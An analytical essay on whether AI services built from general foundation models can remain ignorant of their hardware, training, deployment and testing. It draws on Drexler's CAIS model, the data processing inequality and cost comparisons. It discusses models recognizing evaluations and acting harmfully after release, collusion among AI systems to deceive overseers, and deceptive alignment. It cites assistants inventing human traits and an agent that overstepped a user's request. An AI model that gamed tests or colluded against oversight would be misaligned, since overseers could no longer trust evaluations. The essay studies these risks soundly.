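# Whether AI services built on general foundation models can stay ignorant of their substrate

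## AI services, general models and what a system can know about itself

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user or another system, such as translating a document, recognizing speech or searching the web. Some services work unseen inside larger systems, like the perception and planning components of a self-driving car. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler based his account of advanced AI on such services.

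In Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model, general AI capability comes from many services, including the service of developing new ones. Most earlier writing about superintelligence had instead imagined a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. Suppose a hospital wants a tool for reading a new type of scan, and no such tool exists. Under CAIS, some services interpret the request and propose designs, others train and test a candidate, and others monitor it in use and collect information for the next version. On this view, general intelligence is the capacity to produce new services on demand, and no single component needs to have all of it. The finished tool can be a fixed piece of software that doesn't include the services that built it.

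Many of the services in this picture are task-scoped, meaning developers train and judge them only on the outputs of a bounded task, not on wider effects in the world. For example, developers judge a task-scoped translator on its translations, not on what customers do with them. Drexler expected such a system to know only what its training and inputs supply, and a translator's training does not seem to need to supply facts about the translator itself.

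*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model that can tell testing from real use might do well on its safety tests and then act harmfully after release. A service that did not know it was an AI system, or that tests exist, could not do this, so its ignorance would be useful. But developers now make most language services by adapting a few general models, and those models were trained on a great deal of text about AI.

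### From a general model to a service

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) named these general models "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by a large group at Stanford. A foundation model is pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The group chose the word "foundation" to convey that such a model is an unfinished base for other systems. They wrote that almost all of the best language systems in 2021 were already derived from a handful of these models.

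In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a network cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it has learned how multiplication works. Presumably, predicting the text of a textbook on neural networks also pushes the network to learn how neural networks work.

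Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it receives and answers a question only if an answer is the likely continuation. Developers turn it into an assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's lines. Further training then adjusts the model's parameters to favor replies that the developers prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the usual sequence of pretraining on public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by training to make the model an assistant that fits Anthropic's written statement of values.

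Two more techniques can narrow the result to a task. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Distillation trains one model, usually smaller, to imitate another's outputs. A prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request, changes no parameters but is sometimes enough by itself. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, could do many tasks passably from a plain-language description. So a "translation service" might be a heavily retrained network or a general assistant with three lines of instructions, and a customer could have trouble telling which.

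A service inherits something from its base model however it is adapted. Bommasani and colleagues worried mainly about defects, such as social biases, that pass from one foundation model into everything adapted from it. Knowledge can pass on in the same way. How much of it survives adaptation has to be tested experimentally, and probably differs a lot between a new prompt and a long retraining.

### A contract translator, built two ways

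Imagine a company whose customers upload German commercial contracts and get back English translations. The company could build this service in two ways.

The sentence-pair translator starts as a network with random parameters. Its developers give it a German sentence, compare its English output with a human translation, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this many millions of times. Leading systems worked like this when Drexler wrote. He cites a Google system trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a multilingual version, a single network of 278 million parameters that handled twelve language pairs. The training data for such a network contains only sentences and their translations.

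Drexler thought that a good AI translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and that all this knowledge could serve a task that stayed bounded. The ignorance at issue here is limited to facts about the translator itself.

The adapted translator, which starts from a general language model, has a close real counterpart. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) started with Gemma 3, an open general model, in versions of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on translations by people and by another general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each selected source text, Gemini produced 128 candidate translations, and an automatic scorer filtered for the best. Training on Gemini's translations is a form of distillation by the definition above. The team then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring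 outputs more likely. Most of the scorers measured translation quality, but one covered general abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

Two details of this recipe matter for what the finished service could know. First, the team made general instruction data thirty percent of the fine-tuning mixture so that even this specialist model would not overfit to translation and would still follow other instructions. Second, the recommended prompt opens by telling the model that it is "a professional" translator between the two languages, which, taken literally, describes a human's job.

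Legal translation gives a reason to care about the adapted version. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on Swiss laws, press releases and headnotes (short summaries of court decisions). The strongest general models, given only a prompt, did best across all the document types. Specialized translation systems did well on laws but were weaker on headnotes. Fine-tuning improved small models, but they still trailed the strongest general models.

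### Five things a translator could know about itself

A system's substrate is its hardware, its software and the trained network itself. An AI translator could also have information about things beyond its substrate, such as how its network was produced and what someone is using it for now. It helps to distinguish five things a system might know about itself: what kind of thing it is, what hardware it runs on, how it was trained, where it is deployed, and whether someone is testing it. Recognizing a test is called evaluation awareness.

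In this section, a system "knows" something if training or the current input has put information into the network that its outputs can draw on. This implies nothing about consciousness. The discussion below describes the most that each translator could know, and a real system may know less.

| Item | Sentence-pair translator | Adapted translator |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | The English for "neural network", if its sentence pairs include the term | What language models are and how they work; perhaps a trained habit of calling itself one |
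| Hardware | Names of chips and servers that occur in supply contracts | What chips and data centers companies use for such models |
| Training | Stray sentences about machine learning, with no account of its own training | The usual stages, from papers and code about earlier models |
| Deployment | Whatever the text in front of it reveals | The same, plus its prompt and a general idea of how companies use AI translation |
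| Testing | Differences between typical test sentences and typical contracts | What published tests look like and why developers run them |

The right-hand column follows a forecast by Berglund and colleagues, who expected that as language models grew, their picture of the world would come to include earlier language models, the companies behind them and the hardware they run on. But no account of the finished translator existed during its pretraining, so what it learned then was about similar models. It has to infer facts about itself from generalizations such as "models like this usually run on such chips", and those inferences can be wrong.

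Real assistants can evidently give the right answer about what kind of thing they are and still be badly wrong about their hardware. *Me, Myself, and AI*, a 2024 paper on measuring models' knowledge of themselves, observes that developers train assistants to say they are large language models. Yet Marks and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. They also describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. They attribute such claims to the assistant drawing on the characters in its pretraining text, most of whom are human.

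This patchiness is a reason not to treat self-knowledge as a single quantity. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five ascending levels. A system first recognizes that it is an AI, then what context it is in, then how its training worked, then reasons about what its outputs mean for its own future, and finally predicts its own behavior. These levels are part of an argument and are not based on an experiment. None is specific to hardware, and the upper levels concern what a system does with its knowledge more than what the knowledge is about. The order may be natural for a system that works everything out by reasoning, but a model that picks up facts from its training text need not acquire them in that order.

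### Having the facts, applying them, acting on them

The question "Does the translator know that it is an AI?" combines three conditions, and a system can meet some without meeting all of them. It might have learned general facts about AI, it might recognize that those facts apply to itself, and that recognition might change what it writes.

Berglund and colleagues use an analogy from philosophy to explain the step from holding facts to applying them. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about an actor called Brad Pitt. He now knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that the actor needs a daily medicine for a serious condition, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be the actor. Philosophers call the knowledge he lacks self-locating knowledge. Likewise, a language model could have learned a full account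 of how developers test language models and never connect it with the input it is processing.

Suppose that one of the German contracts is for the purchase of an AI translation service, and that clause 14 lets the buyer cancel if the error rate passes two percent. To translate the clause well, a system needs some general knowledge of AI translation and error rates. Recognition would also require an internal state that links "the service" in clause 14 with the system doing the translating. Even with that link, the English clause might come out exactly as it would have without it. The third condition holds only if the link changes the wording, for example by softening the buyer's right to cancel.

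Outputs are a poor guide to which condition holds. If a German text contains the sentence "I am a language model", a competent translator writes the same sentence in English, and this reveals nothing about the translator itself. A translator might also do better on test sentences than on real contracts because the test sentences are shorter and cleaner, without recognizing that it is being tested.

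There is some evidence that a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior much. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, and that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic described the effects on its behavior so far as "only modest". That still means there was some effect, and evaluations can detect effects only in the behaviors they measure.

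The standard terms do not match these conditions one to one. A self-model is information inside a system that represents the system itself and can affect its outputs. General facts about AI qualify only once something ties them to the system and they can affect its outputs, even if they do not do so in a given case. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. Definitions of this term vary, so the same translator could meet one and fail another. *Me, Myself, and AI* applies the term to the knowledge alone, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the ability to act on it. Berglund and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires a model to understand the development of models like itself in technical detail, about as well as a human engineer.

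The question is whether the adapted translator can do its job well while lacking some or all of this knowledge. The answer for hardware may differ from the answer for testing. The translator's performance has to be judged against a general model with nothing removed, because a competitor could offer that model to the same customers. Lacking the knowledge can mean that the facts are absent, that they are present but not connected to the system itself, or that they are connected but don't affect the English text. A developer would have to use very different methods to build a translator trained on nothing about language models and one trained on thousands of papers about them that never connects them to itself, though both would be ignorant of themselves.

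## Drexler's case that a service knows only what it is given

The simplest kind of ignorance is never having received the facts. Several sections of the 2019 report give reasons to expect it, which combine roughly as follows. A system has no information beyond what its training and inputs supply, and developers can control that supply. Pressure for efficiency works against keeping, or working out, anything the task does not need, and developers usually have no reason to tell a service about its wider circumstances. Drexler was writing about information of every sort in these passages. Applied to a service's knowledge of itself, the argument implies that a typical service would know very little about what it is or where it runs.

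### Information that never went in

Section 9 of the report starts from the fact that people mostly cannot interpret neural networks, and Drexler thought it unwise to count on that changing. But developers can know what went into a network without understanding what happened inside it. The absent-information premise is that whatever is absent from a system's inputs, "in both training and use", will also be absent from its algorithms, internal state and outputs.

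A clever system can infer things that nobody told it, but Drexler replied that inference blurs the boundary of what it knows only within limits. Nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Drexler (2015) had made the same point at more length four years earlier in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, which asked whether a system with no specific knowledge would guess a Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec dictionary. Intelligence doesn't help, because vocabulary is a product of historical accident. So is most of the content of most academic fields, and even chemistry depends on quantities such as the mass of the electron, which a system would have to learn from somewhere.

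The make of chip that runs a translation service is also a contingent fact of this kind. A system that had seen only theorems could not work out which company made its processor, however good it was at proving them.

That 2015 report also contains what is probably the best objection to the premise. Drexler wrote that bounds on inference are sometimes clear, but that for samples of "informal world knowledge" the extent of what a system could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He added that in some domains the tasks themselves carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. Ordinary web text is a very informal sample, so the premise is well supported for a theorem prover or a circuit designer but much weaker for anything that processes prose.

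Developers can partly check whether a network has picked up a particular kind of information. In Section 9.6, Drexler suggests training a second network to extract that information from the first network's internal representations. If the second network succeeds, the information is there. If it fails, the information is probably not there, unless something has deliberately made the representations hard to read, a case that Drexler sets aside.

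### The premise as an inequality

Drexler put the premise in words. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, gives it an exact form. It needs four quantities:

- K is a fact about the substrate that could have been otherwise, such as which of eight chips the service runs on.
- D is everything used in training, including feedback such as ratings of the system's outputs.
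- X is what the system receives in use, such as a prompt and a German contract.
- Y is the output, here the English translation.

The theorem also uses mutual information, written I(A;B). This is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. If K affects Y only through D and X, then

I(K;Y) ≤ I(K;D,X).

In words, the output cannot carry more information about the chip than the training data and inputs together carry.

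Suppose all eight chips are equally likely, which gives three bits of uncertainty. If the sentence pairs and contracts would have been the same whichever chip the company had chosen, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be too. Someone who read every translation the service ever produced would still have a one-in-eight chance of guessing the chip. Now suppose the inputs include the company's order for servers, which rules out all but two of the chips. That leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the inputs carry two bits about K, and the translation can carry at most two. A more intelligent system might get closer to that limit, but it could not exceed it.

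The proof is short. There are two ways to add up the information that D, X and Y together carry about K:

I(K;D,X) + I(K;Y|D,X) = I(K;Y) + I(K;D,X|Y).

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The second term on the left is what the output would add for someone who already had all the data and inputs, which is zero by assumption. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(K;Y) cannot be larger than I(K;D,X). The same proof works if Y stands for the network's internal state, which Drexler's premise also covers.

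The inequality also explains two controls that section 9.4 places at the boundaries of a system. One concerns services that pass messages to each other. A component cannot transfer information it doesn't have, even in messages no human can decode. By the inequality, a message carries no more information about K than its sender received, so the next component can get no more than that from the message. The guarantee covers the whole system only if every component is equally ignorant, since a component with more information about K could pass it to the others.

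The other control is over memory. Digital systems can keep task performance separate from long-term learning, so a developer can start every job from the same stored state. X is then only the current contract. If the service carried notes from one job to the next, X would include every contract it had processed, even a stray server order from last year.

### What happens when the training data describes AI

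For the sentence-pair translator, the right-hand side of the inequality is small for most facts about the substrate. It can be much larger for the adapted translator, whose D includes everything its foundation model read in pretraining.

That text describes only other systems, but D can still carry information about K without K causing anything in it. The two are correlated because companies that build language services make similar choices. If published papers show that only two of the eight chips are used for such models, then D supplies two bits about K before the translator is given its first contract. For broader facts, such as whether the system is a neural network or how developers usually train one, D may supply nearly everything there is to know. The inequality then means only that the output can't carry more information about K than exists, which is true of any output.

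The theorem still holds in this case, but it no longer guarantees anything useful. It also doesn't show that the adapted translator knows about its substrate, because a high upper bound on what the translator could know is compatible with it knowing little. Experiments would have to determine whether such a system picks up the facts and applies them to itself.

Fine-tuning cannot restore the guarantee. Even if a general model's last million training examples were all sentence pairs for translation, D still includes the earlier training data, and adding data never lowers I(K;D,X). Fine-tuning might remove information about chips from the network, which would lower the left-hand side, but a developer would have to measure whether this had happened.

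Another assumption, that K affects Y only through D and X, can fail because of differences in hardware. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, and when two words are almost equally likely, that difference can decide between them, so the output depends directly on the chip. The assumption is even less realistic for facts about the network itself, which is also part of the substrate. Larger networks tend to translate better, so a reader could estimate the network's size from the quality of the English.

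This last example shows that mutual information differs from knowledge. An expert reader can infer from a clumsy translation that the network is small, even if the network does not represent its own size. Positive mutual information therefore does not establish a self-model, although zero mutual information would establish ignorance, at least as far as the outputs go.

### Does efficiency remove unused knowledge?

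Drexler also had a reason to expect ignorance that does not depend on keeping facts out of the training data. In Section 8, he argues that optimizing a system for one task limits what else it can do, as a race car can't carry a load of passengers. Likewise, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, because abilities outside the task use resources and optimization that accounts for resource use will exclude them. He writes in Section 11.6 that optimized components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", which extends the argument from abilities to thinking.

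Drexler's argument requires that the task be bounded and that the developers put a price on resources. That price need not match the real one, and they could set it high to remove unneeded information, modeling and planning.

Suppose developers choose the network that minimizes E + λC, where E is its error on the task, C is the computing it uses, and λ is the weight they give to computing use. Dropping a piece of knowledge is then worthwhile if it lowers λC by more than it raises E. Facts about AI chips are almost useless for translating a lease, so even a tiny reduction in computing would justify dropping them from a system that does nothing else.

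A foundation model has thousands of tasks, and its E is an average over all of them. Programmers ask it to fix code that trains neural networks, students ask it how chatbots work, and investors ask it about chip makers. If losing its knowledge of AI would double the error on one request in a hundred, the loss would raise E by about one percent (assuming that errors are similar across tasks). This knowledge is therefore on-task for the model, even though it is off-task for the translation service built on it. Since developers optimize the model, stronger optimization should improve its knowledge of AI. This seems to me to count against Drexler's premise, and it follows from his own reasoning when applied to the general model.

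The saving in C may be close to zero as well. A typical network of fixed size does the same number of calculations per word whether or not some of its parameters encode facts about chips. A small network that stores facts about chips does have less room for grammar. But two of Drexler's examples in section 21 suggest that a network can hold extra knowledge with little loss of quality or efficiency. Google's translation network for twelve language pairs had no more parameters than the version for a single pair, and its quality was "reasonably close" to that of the best single-pair models. A customer who needed only one pair would have lost little by using it. Another Google design, which divided a network into many specialized parts, or "experts", reached 137 billion parameters, more than a thousandfold increase in capacity, with only minor losses in computational efficiency.

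Section 9.4 makes the more careful claim that a trained system will not perform tasks that are "both costly and irrelevant". This wording allows a system to keep irrelevant knowledge if doing so takes few resources. The premise is more convincing about what a system does than about what it stores. Developers would notice if a translation system spent ten minutes reasoning about its own situation before each clause, because it would be slow and expensive, whereas an unused fact in its parameters adds almost nothing to their expenses.

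Developers could make the pressure much stronger by making small size an explicit target, which ordinary training of a general model does not do. Drexler's main proposal in the 2015 report was to have AI systems search for the most compact system that could still learn, so that bulky specific knowledge such as vocabulary would drop out. He called this distillation, by which he meant compression, not training one model to imitate another. Developers would then teach each compact learner a single specialty from audited material, and could compress it again afterwards.

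### Leaving out general circumstances

Drexler comes closest to a claim about situational awareness in section 20, which concerns a different problem. He wanted to use several superintelligent question-answering systems to check one another, and the standard objection was that they might collude to deceive people. He listed conditions that disrupt collusion, including large numbers of systems, diverse histories and objectives, and a lack of common knowledge about strategically relevant circumstances. He then argued that good engineering tends to produce these conditions anyway. Developers would naturally give each system the information relevant to its own problem, "typically omitting knowledge of general circumstances".

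This is a claim about developers' habits, and it was reasonable for the systems of 2019. Nobody assembling German and English sentence pairs would have thought to add articles about AI companies. But the web text used to train a foundation model already contains those articles, and a developer has to do extra work to leave them out. Services adapted from the same model also share a history, which Drexler listed among the conditions that make collusion easier.

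Drexler's argument against collusion could survive even if services know more than they are given, because it doesn't rest on ignorance alone. Developers can still run fixed models on one question at a time and employ critics with opposing objectives. In a footnote, Drexler even granted, for the sake of argument, that systems might infer a great deal from very little, and he thought such systems would recognize collusion as risky. His January 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, changes "typically omitting" to "often omitting" and refers specifically to training. It still assumes that developers can constrain what information systems receive.

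### Broad knowledge and a bounded task

Drexler's defense of AI services in Section 21 does not depend on their ignorance. He argued that bounded behavior does not require bounded knowledge, using machine translation as his example. A translator takes in a string of text and returns another. Wide knowledge of the world would improve its translations without giving it anything else to do, and he expected strong incentives to supply that knowledge.

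Drexler had some evidence that translation networks were already learning more than word substitutions. In Google's multilingual system, sentences with the same meaning had similar internal encodings across languages, clearly separate from those of sentences with other meanings. He took this to show that the network represented meaning in a largely language-independent form. He expected later systems to have modules for subjects such as chemistry and history, with soft boundaries that developers would draw for efficiency, without trying to restrict the knowledge in any module.

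In Section 9 of the 2019 report, then, Drexler claims only that AI services will be ignorant of what developers leave out. He does not predict in the report that they will know nothing about AI. In Section 8 he expects such ignorance where developers optimize a system for one bounded task and penalize its use of resources, and in Section 20 he treats it as a common result of sensible design. For translation and other tasks that call for wide knowledge of the human world, he claims only that the task stays bounded.

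These two defenses are in tension. Translating contracts for AI services already requires some knowledge of AI, and the more the translator knows, the weaker the guarantee based on what it doesn't know. That leaves the claim that the translator will use this knowledge only to translate.

Describing the translator as a string-to-string function does little to support that claim, since the description fits a general chatbot equally well, and a string can contain a persuasive lie or a computer virus. The support has to come from how the translator was trained. The sentence-pair translator's parameters came entirely from practice at translation, so there is little reason to expect any other behavior from it. But the adapted translator was a general text predictor first, and a recipe like TranslateGemma's deliberately keeps some of its ability at other tasks.

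Drexler did not settle how many tasks would resemble translation. He thought broad knowledge was harmless in itself for services as different as driving cars and engineering a city's transport system, but warned that the same knowledge could create enormous risks in autonomous corporations that maximized profit without constraint.

### What Drexler has said since

The 2019 report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early general language model. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) objected that the report had neglected foundation models and gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, which costs more than adapting an existing general model.

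Drexler published a reassessment in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, but language models had shown how one general technology could provide many distinct ones, from translation to medical question answering. He still thought his abstract model had held up well. Developers continue to specialize general models through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, and he concluded, "General capabilities can support focused roles."

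That seems right about roles, but giving a general model a role doesn't limit what it knows. A prompt that tells it to translate a contract removes nothing from D. Drexler nonetheless judged current uses of language models to be consistent with section 9. He was more guarded in his comments on section 21, where he called the task focus of these models "flawed, but bounded". He also found it "far from reassuring" that a model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily try to act out the worst kinds of agent, with or without a rational reason.

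Drexler's 2024 posts in the newsletter *AI Prospects* were mostly about software, security and strategy, but in November 2025 he returned to what models absorb from their training data. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) describes a "mimicry channel", in which language models learn to model people who value their own survival and pursue power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context activates them. He considered such patterns easier to modify than the drives that evolution built into animals. One topic he left for later was how better self-models might improve alignment, so he evidently does not think developers should always minimize a model's self-knowledge.

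In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler based his case for safety mainly on how people organize AI systems. In his proposal, some systems propose plans, others criticize them, humans choose, and specialized systems carry out bounded tasks. This structure would produce trustworthy results even if individual components were unreliable. He still listed deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims, among the real risks.

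The absent-information premise does reappear, adapted to foundation models, in a footnote to one of these later pieces, *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025). Drexler considered a model whose job is to direct other models. It would need to know what to ask for, but would not need encyclopedic knowledge. Developers could therefore limit what it knows "by filtering and rewriting training data", and give it selective access to outside resources for the rest. In terms of the inequality, this would deliberately shrink D, whereas the 2019 argument could rely on D already being narrow. The outside resources would need the same care, because every answer the model looks up becomes part of X.

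## Why competition favors services derived from general models

A company could still train its contract translator on sentence pairs alone, and it would know very little about itself. But the translator would have to compete with ones that rivals adapt from a general model. How common such ignorance is in practice therefore depends on how it affects a service's price and quality.

### Sharing the cost of training

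In his 2023 essay on Drexler's model, Matthew Barnett explained the price advantage of general models with hypothetical figures. Suppose developers could either train a system from scratch for each task, such as translating languages, stacking boxes or driving cars, at $1 trillion per task, or spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. For one task, both approaches cost $1 trillion. For ten tasks, separate training costs $10 trillion, while the general model and its ten adaptations cost $1.009 trillion.

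Let G be the cost of the general model, A the cost of adapting it to one task, and S the cost of training a model for one task from scratch. For n tasks, the general route is cheaper when G + nA < nS, or n > G/(S − A). With Barnett's figures, G/(S − A) is exactly 1, so the general route is cheaper for two or more tasks.

The advantage is smaller for simple tasks. If a classifier costs $1 million to build from scratch and $100,000 to adapt from a general model, a $1 billion general model saves money only if it is adapted for more than 1,111 such classifiers. But a company that wants one classifier can use a general model that someone else has already built, so it compares $1 million with $100,000 plus whatever the model's owner charges.

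Drexler had already pointed out in 2019 that a thousand self-driving cars can share one training process, which cuts the training cost per car to a thousandth. But his cars all did similar work, while Barnett's argument spreads the cost over different tasks, which helps only if learning one task makes the others easier. Drexler doubted that it would, because networks at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. Foundation models have since largely settled that question in Barnett's favor.

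Barnett also inferred that only a few firms could afford to supply the best foundation models. Their customers do not choose the training data. A supplier could also spread the costs of a general model trained on no text about AI, so the argument favors broad training whether or not it includes such text. But unless the supplier was willing to sell that model to everyone, it would have to train it as a second model and pay most of G again.

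### When a smaller model pays for itself

Large models are expensive to run, which is the main pressure toward narrower services. Barnett expected developers to adapt a model to a task and then compress it as far as the task allowed. He thought translation probably needed far less computing than a chief executive's job, which might need all the generality available.

Specializing pays when

V × s > F,

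where V is the number of calls the service will handle, s is the saving per call, and F is the one-off cost of specializing. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Take the bottom of that range, and suppose that the large model costs 4 cents per call and the small one 0.4 cents, so that s is 3.6 cents. If fine-tuning a small model on the large one's outputs costs $20,000, including data and testing, the company recovers the money after about 556,000 calls. If training an equally good small model from scratch costs $5 million, it needs about 139 million calls.

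These prices are invented, but they show why a high call volume doesn't by itself favor training from scratch. Beyond 139 million calls, the from-scratch model is cheaper overall than the large general model, but still more expensive than the small derived model, which costs the same to run and $4.98 million less to make. If a narrower design cut the from-scratch model's running cost to 0.3 cents per call, it would need almost five billion calls to become cheaper overall than the derived model.

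Deriving a model is cheap partly because the large model is already doing the job. The position paper proposes logging calls to the large model and fine-tuning a small replacement on the logs, which takes only a few GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that if a teacher model already exists or will teach many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to an amount of computing that rises with the student's size. Ordinary pretraining is the better choice for a developer who would have to train a teacher for only one student.

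*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tests small models in a working home-automation system. The system calls models for five tasks: sorting requests, classifying home commands, choosing devices, planning automations, and writing code for those automations. The paper compares seven locally run models with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which run on remote servers and cost money per call.

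The best all-round local model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, was statistically indistinguishable from both Claude models on every kind of call except writing code, where it scored 80 percent, against 94 for Haiku and 100 for Sonnet. It may still be worse on other calls. In choosing devices, it disagreed with Sonnet on five of 116 cases, and Sonnet was right in all five. In a live trial, the team sent only planning and coding to the remote model and succeeded on 39 of 43 tasks, the same number as when they sent it everything. Remote calls cost 28 percent as much as before, not counting the cost of the local machine.

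The small models in this test were all general language models, and the team gave them the same prompts as the large ones. Developers can evidently cut running costs a great deal without narrowing the training data, although a smaller network may have room for fewer facts about AI.

### The price of withholding context

Choosing devices accounted for 81 percent of that system's spending on remote models, because the prompt for this call contains the building's entire device list, which averages about 28,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model needs the list to identify which lamp to turn off. Nobody included it to make the model aware of its situation.

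*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay*, a short forum post, argues that a model works better when it knows more about its environment, so in most real uses the incentives strongly favor giving it as much context as possible. For example, a programmer might give the coding tool Claude Code a whole project, including its history. The post makes exceptions for evaluations and a few real settings, such as blind reviews. It offers no measurements, but the argument seems right for any service whose quality depends on local details.

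Translation is such a service. The contract translator would probably do better with the client's glossary, the earlier contracts in the same deal, and a note about who will read the English. A company that withheld this material to keep its translator ignorant would sell worse translations. By supplying it, the customer enlarges X in the previous section's inequality. Most of the material describes the client and has no bearing on chips or training. But a note that a lawyer will check the machine's draft before signature would reveal to the translator that it is a machine and that someone will inspect its work.

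Services also face some pressure to limit context, since long prompts cost money and breadth can hurt performance. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compares ten leading models in domain-specific settings and as general agents. Most did 10 to 30 percent worse, in relative terms, as general agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60 percent on reasoning tasks. Customers therefore have a reason to give a service less context, but they will cut what is irrelevant to its task. They can remove the address of the data center without making the translation worse, but they may well keep the note about the lawyer, because it could affect how the translator handles an ambiguous clause. So at this stage it is easier to keep a service ignorant of its hardware than of its deployment.

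### Whether complex work divides into services

Bounded services also require work that can be split into separate pieces. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objected that many complex tasks can't easily be split this way. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide such understanding among several services, or how a service that had it would work with another that wrote essays.

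Ngo accepted modules but objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it connects to the rest, because networks that learned their own internal organization were already beating human designs. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, he argued, combining the services into one system would be more efficient. Ngo thought this left Drexler with a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

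A second objection concerns what services may do. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that tools, which only supply information for people to act on, will lose to agents, which act for themselves, partly because agents are faster. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of decisions, so firms will be tempted to remove the supervisor. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise attributes the labs' work on agents to business sense and user demand.

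The other part of Branwen's argument is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. He also gave a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can decline to act, so it equals the tool where action is useless and beats it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, which can be false. In the home-automation trial, a user asked for the living-room lights to come on when the door opened. The configuration that used the remote model for everything switched on every light in the house, while those with local models replied that there was no door sensor. This is one incident, from a system already able to act, but it shows that a system that can decline to act won't always do so.

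An AI service that acts as an agent needs more information about itself than one that works as a simple tool. A translation service that only returns translated text has little use for such information, but one that also emails the client about a clause, looks up a statute and then revises its draft needs a record of what it has already done and what tools it has.

Drexler answered both objections by arguing that teams of focused components can match a unitary agent. Companies already do things that no individual could, by dividing work among people who know different things. Organic chemistry and financial management require mostly different knowledge, and whoever coordinates a chemical plant needs only a limited part of each. He pictured services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. A mechanism would match each request to a suitable tile, and development services would fill the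 gaps. He argued that putting the same work inside one network would reproduce the division of labor but hide it.

He also thought that focused components would be more reliable. A driving system trained only on roads may never encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so it would benefit from a separate component trained on human behavior in many settings. This is a good argument for broad experience, but a foundation model can also supply it.

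The company analogy has a similar weakness. People specialize partly because they learn slowly and can't copy what a colleague knows, whereas developers can copy a trained network at almost no cost. Drexler granted in 2023 that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his case against building broad abilities into one system.

Ngo's point about shared faculties has held up well for the underlying model, and Drexler's picture is still a fair description of many products built on top of it. The home-automation system, for example, divides its work into five bounded roles with interfaces that its developers understand. But whether a service can stay ignorant of its substrate depends more on the underlying model than on the roles that model fills.

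### Generalists and specialists on the same tasks

In principle, a model can be general without losing quality. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theorem to this effect. It defines excess loss as the prediction error above the unavoidable minimum that remains even when a model's internal representation is used as well as possible. Excess loss is never negative, so if it averages zero over a mixture of tasks, it must be zero on each task. A generalist with no excess loss therefore matches every specialist on the specialist's own task.

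A specialist can also be optimal on its own task while treating two states of the world as the same, provided the task never depends on the difference. A translator of apartment leases could be perfect without distinguishing one chip maker from another. It would do worse only on tasks where the distinction matters. The theorem therefore implies that ignorance makes a service harder to reuse, not that it makes the service bad at its job. This is a disadvantage mainly for a supplier with many customers. Real models have limited capacity and some excess loss, so experiments are needed to show which kind of service wins in practice.

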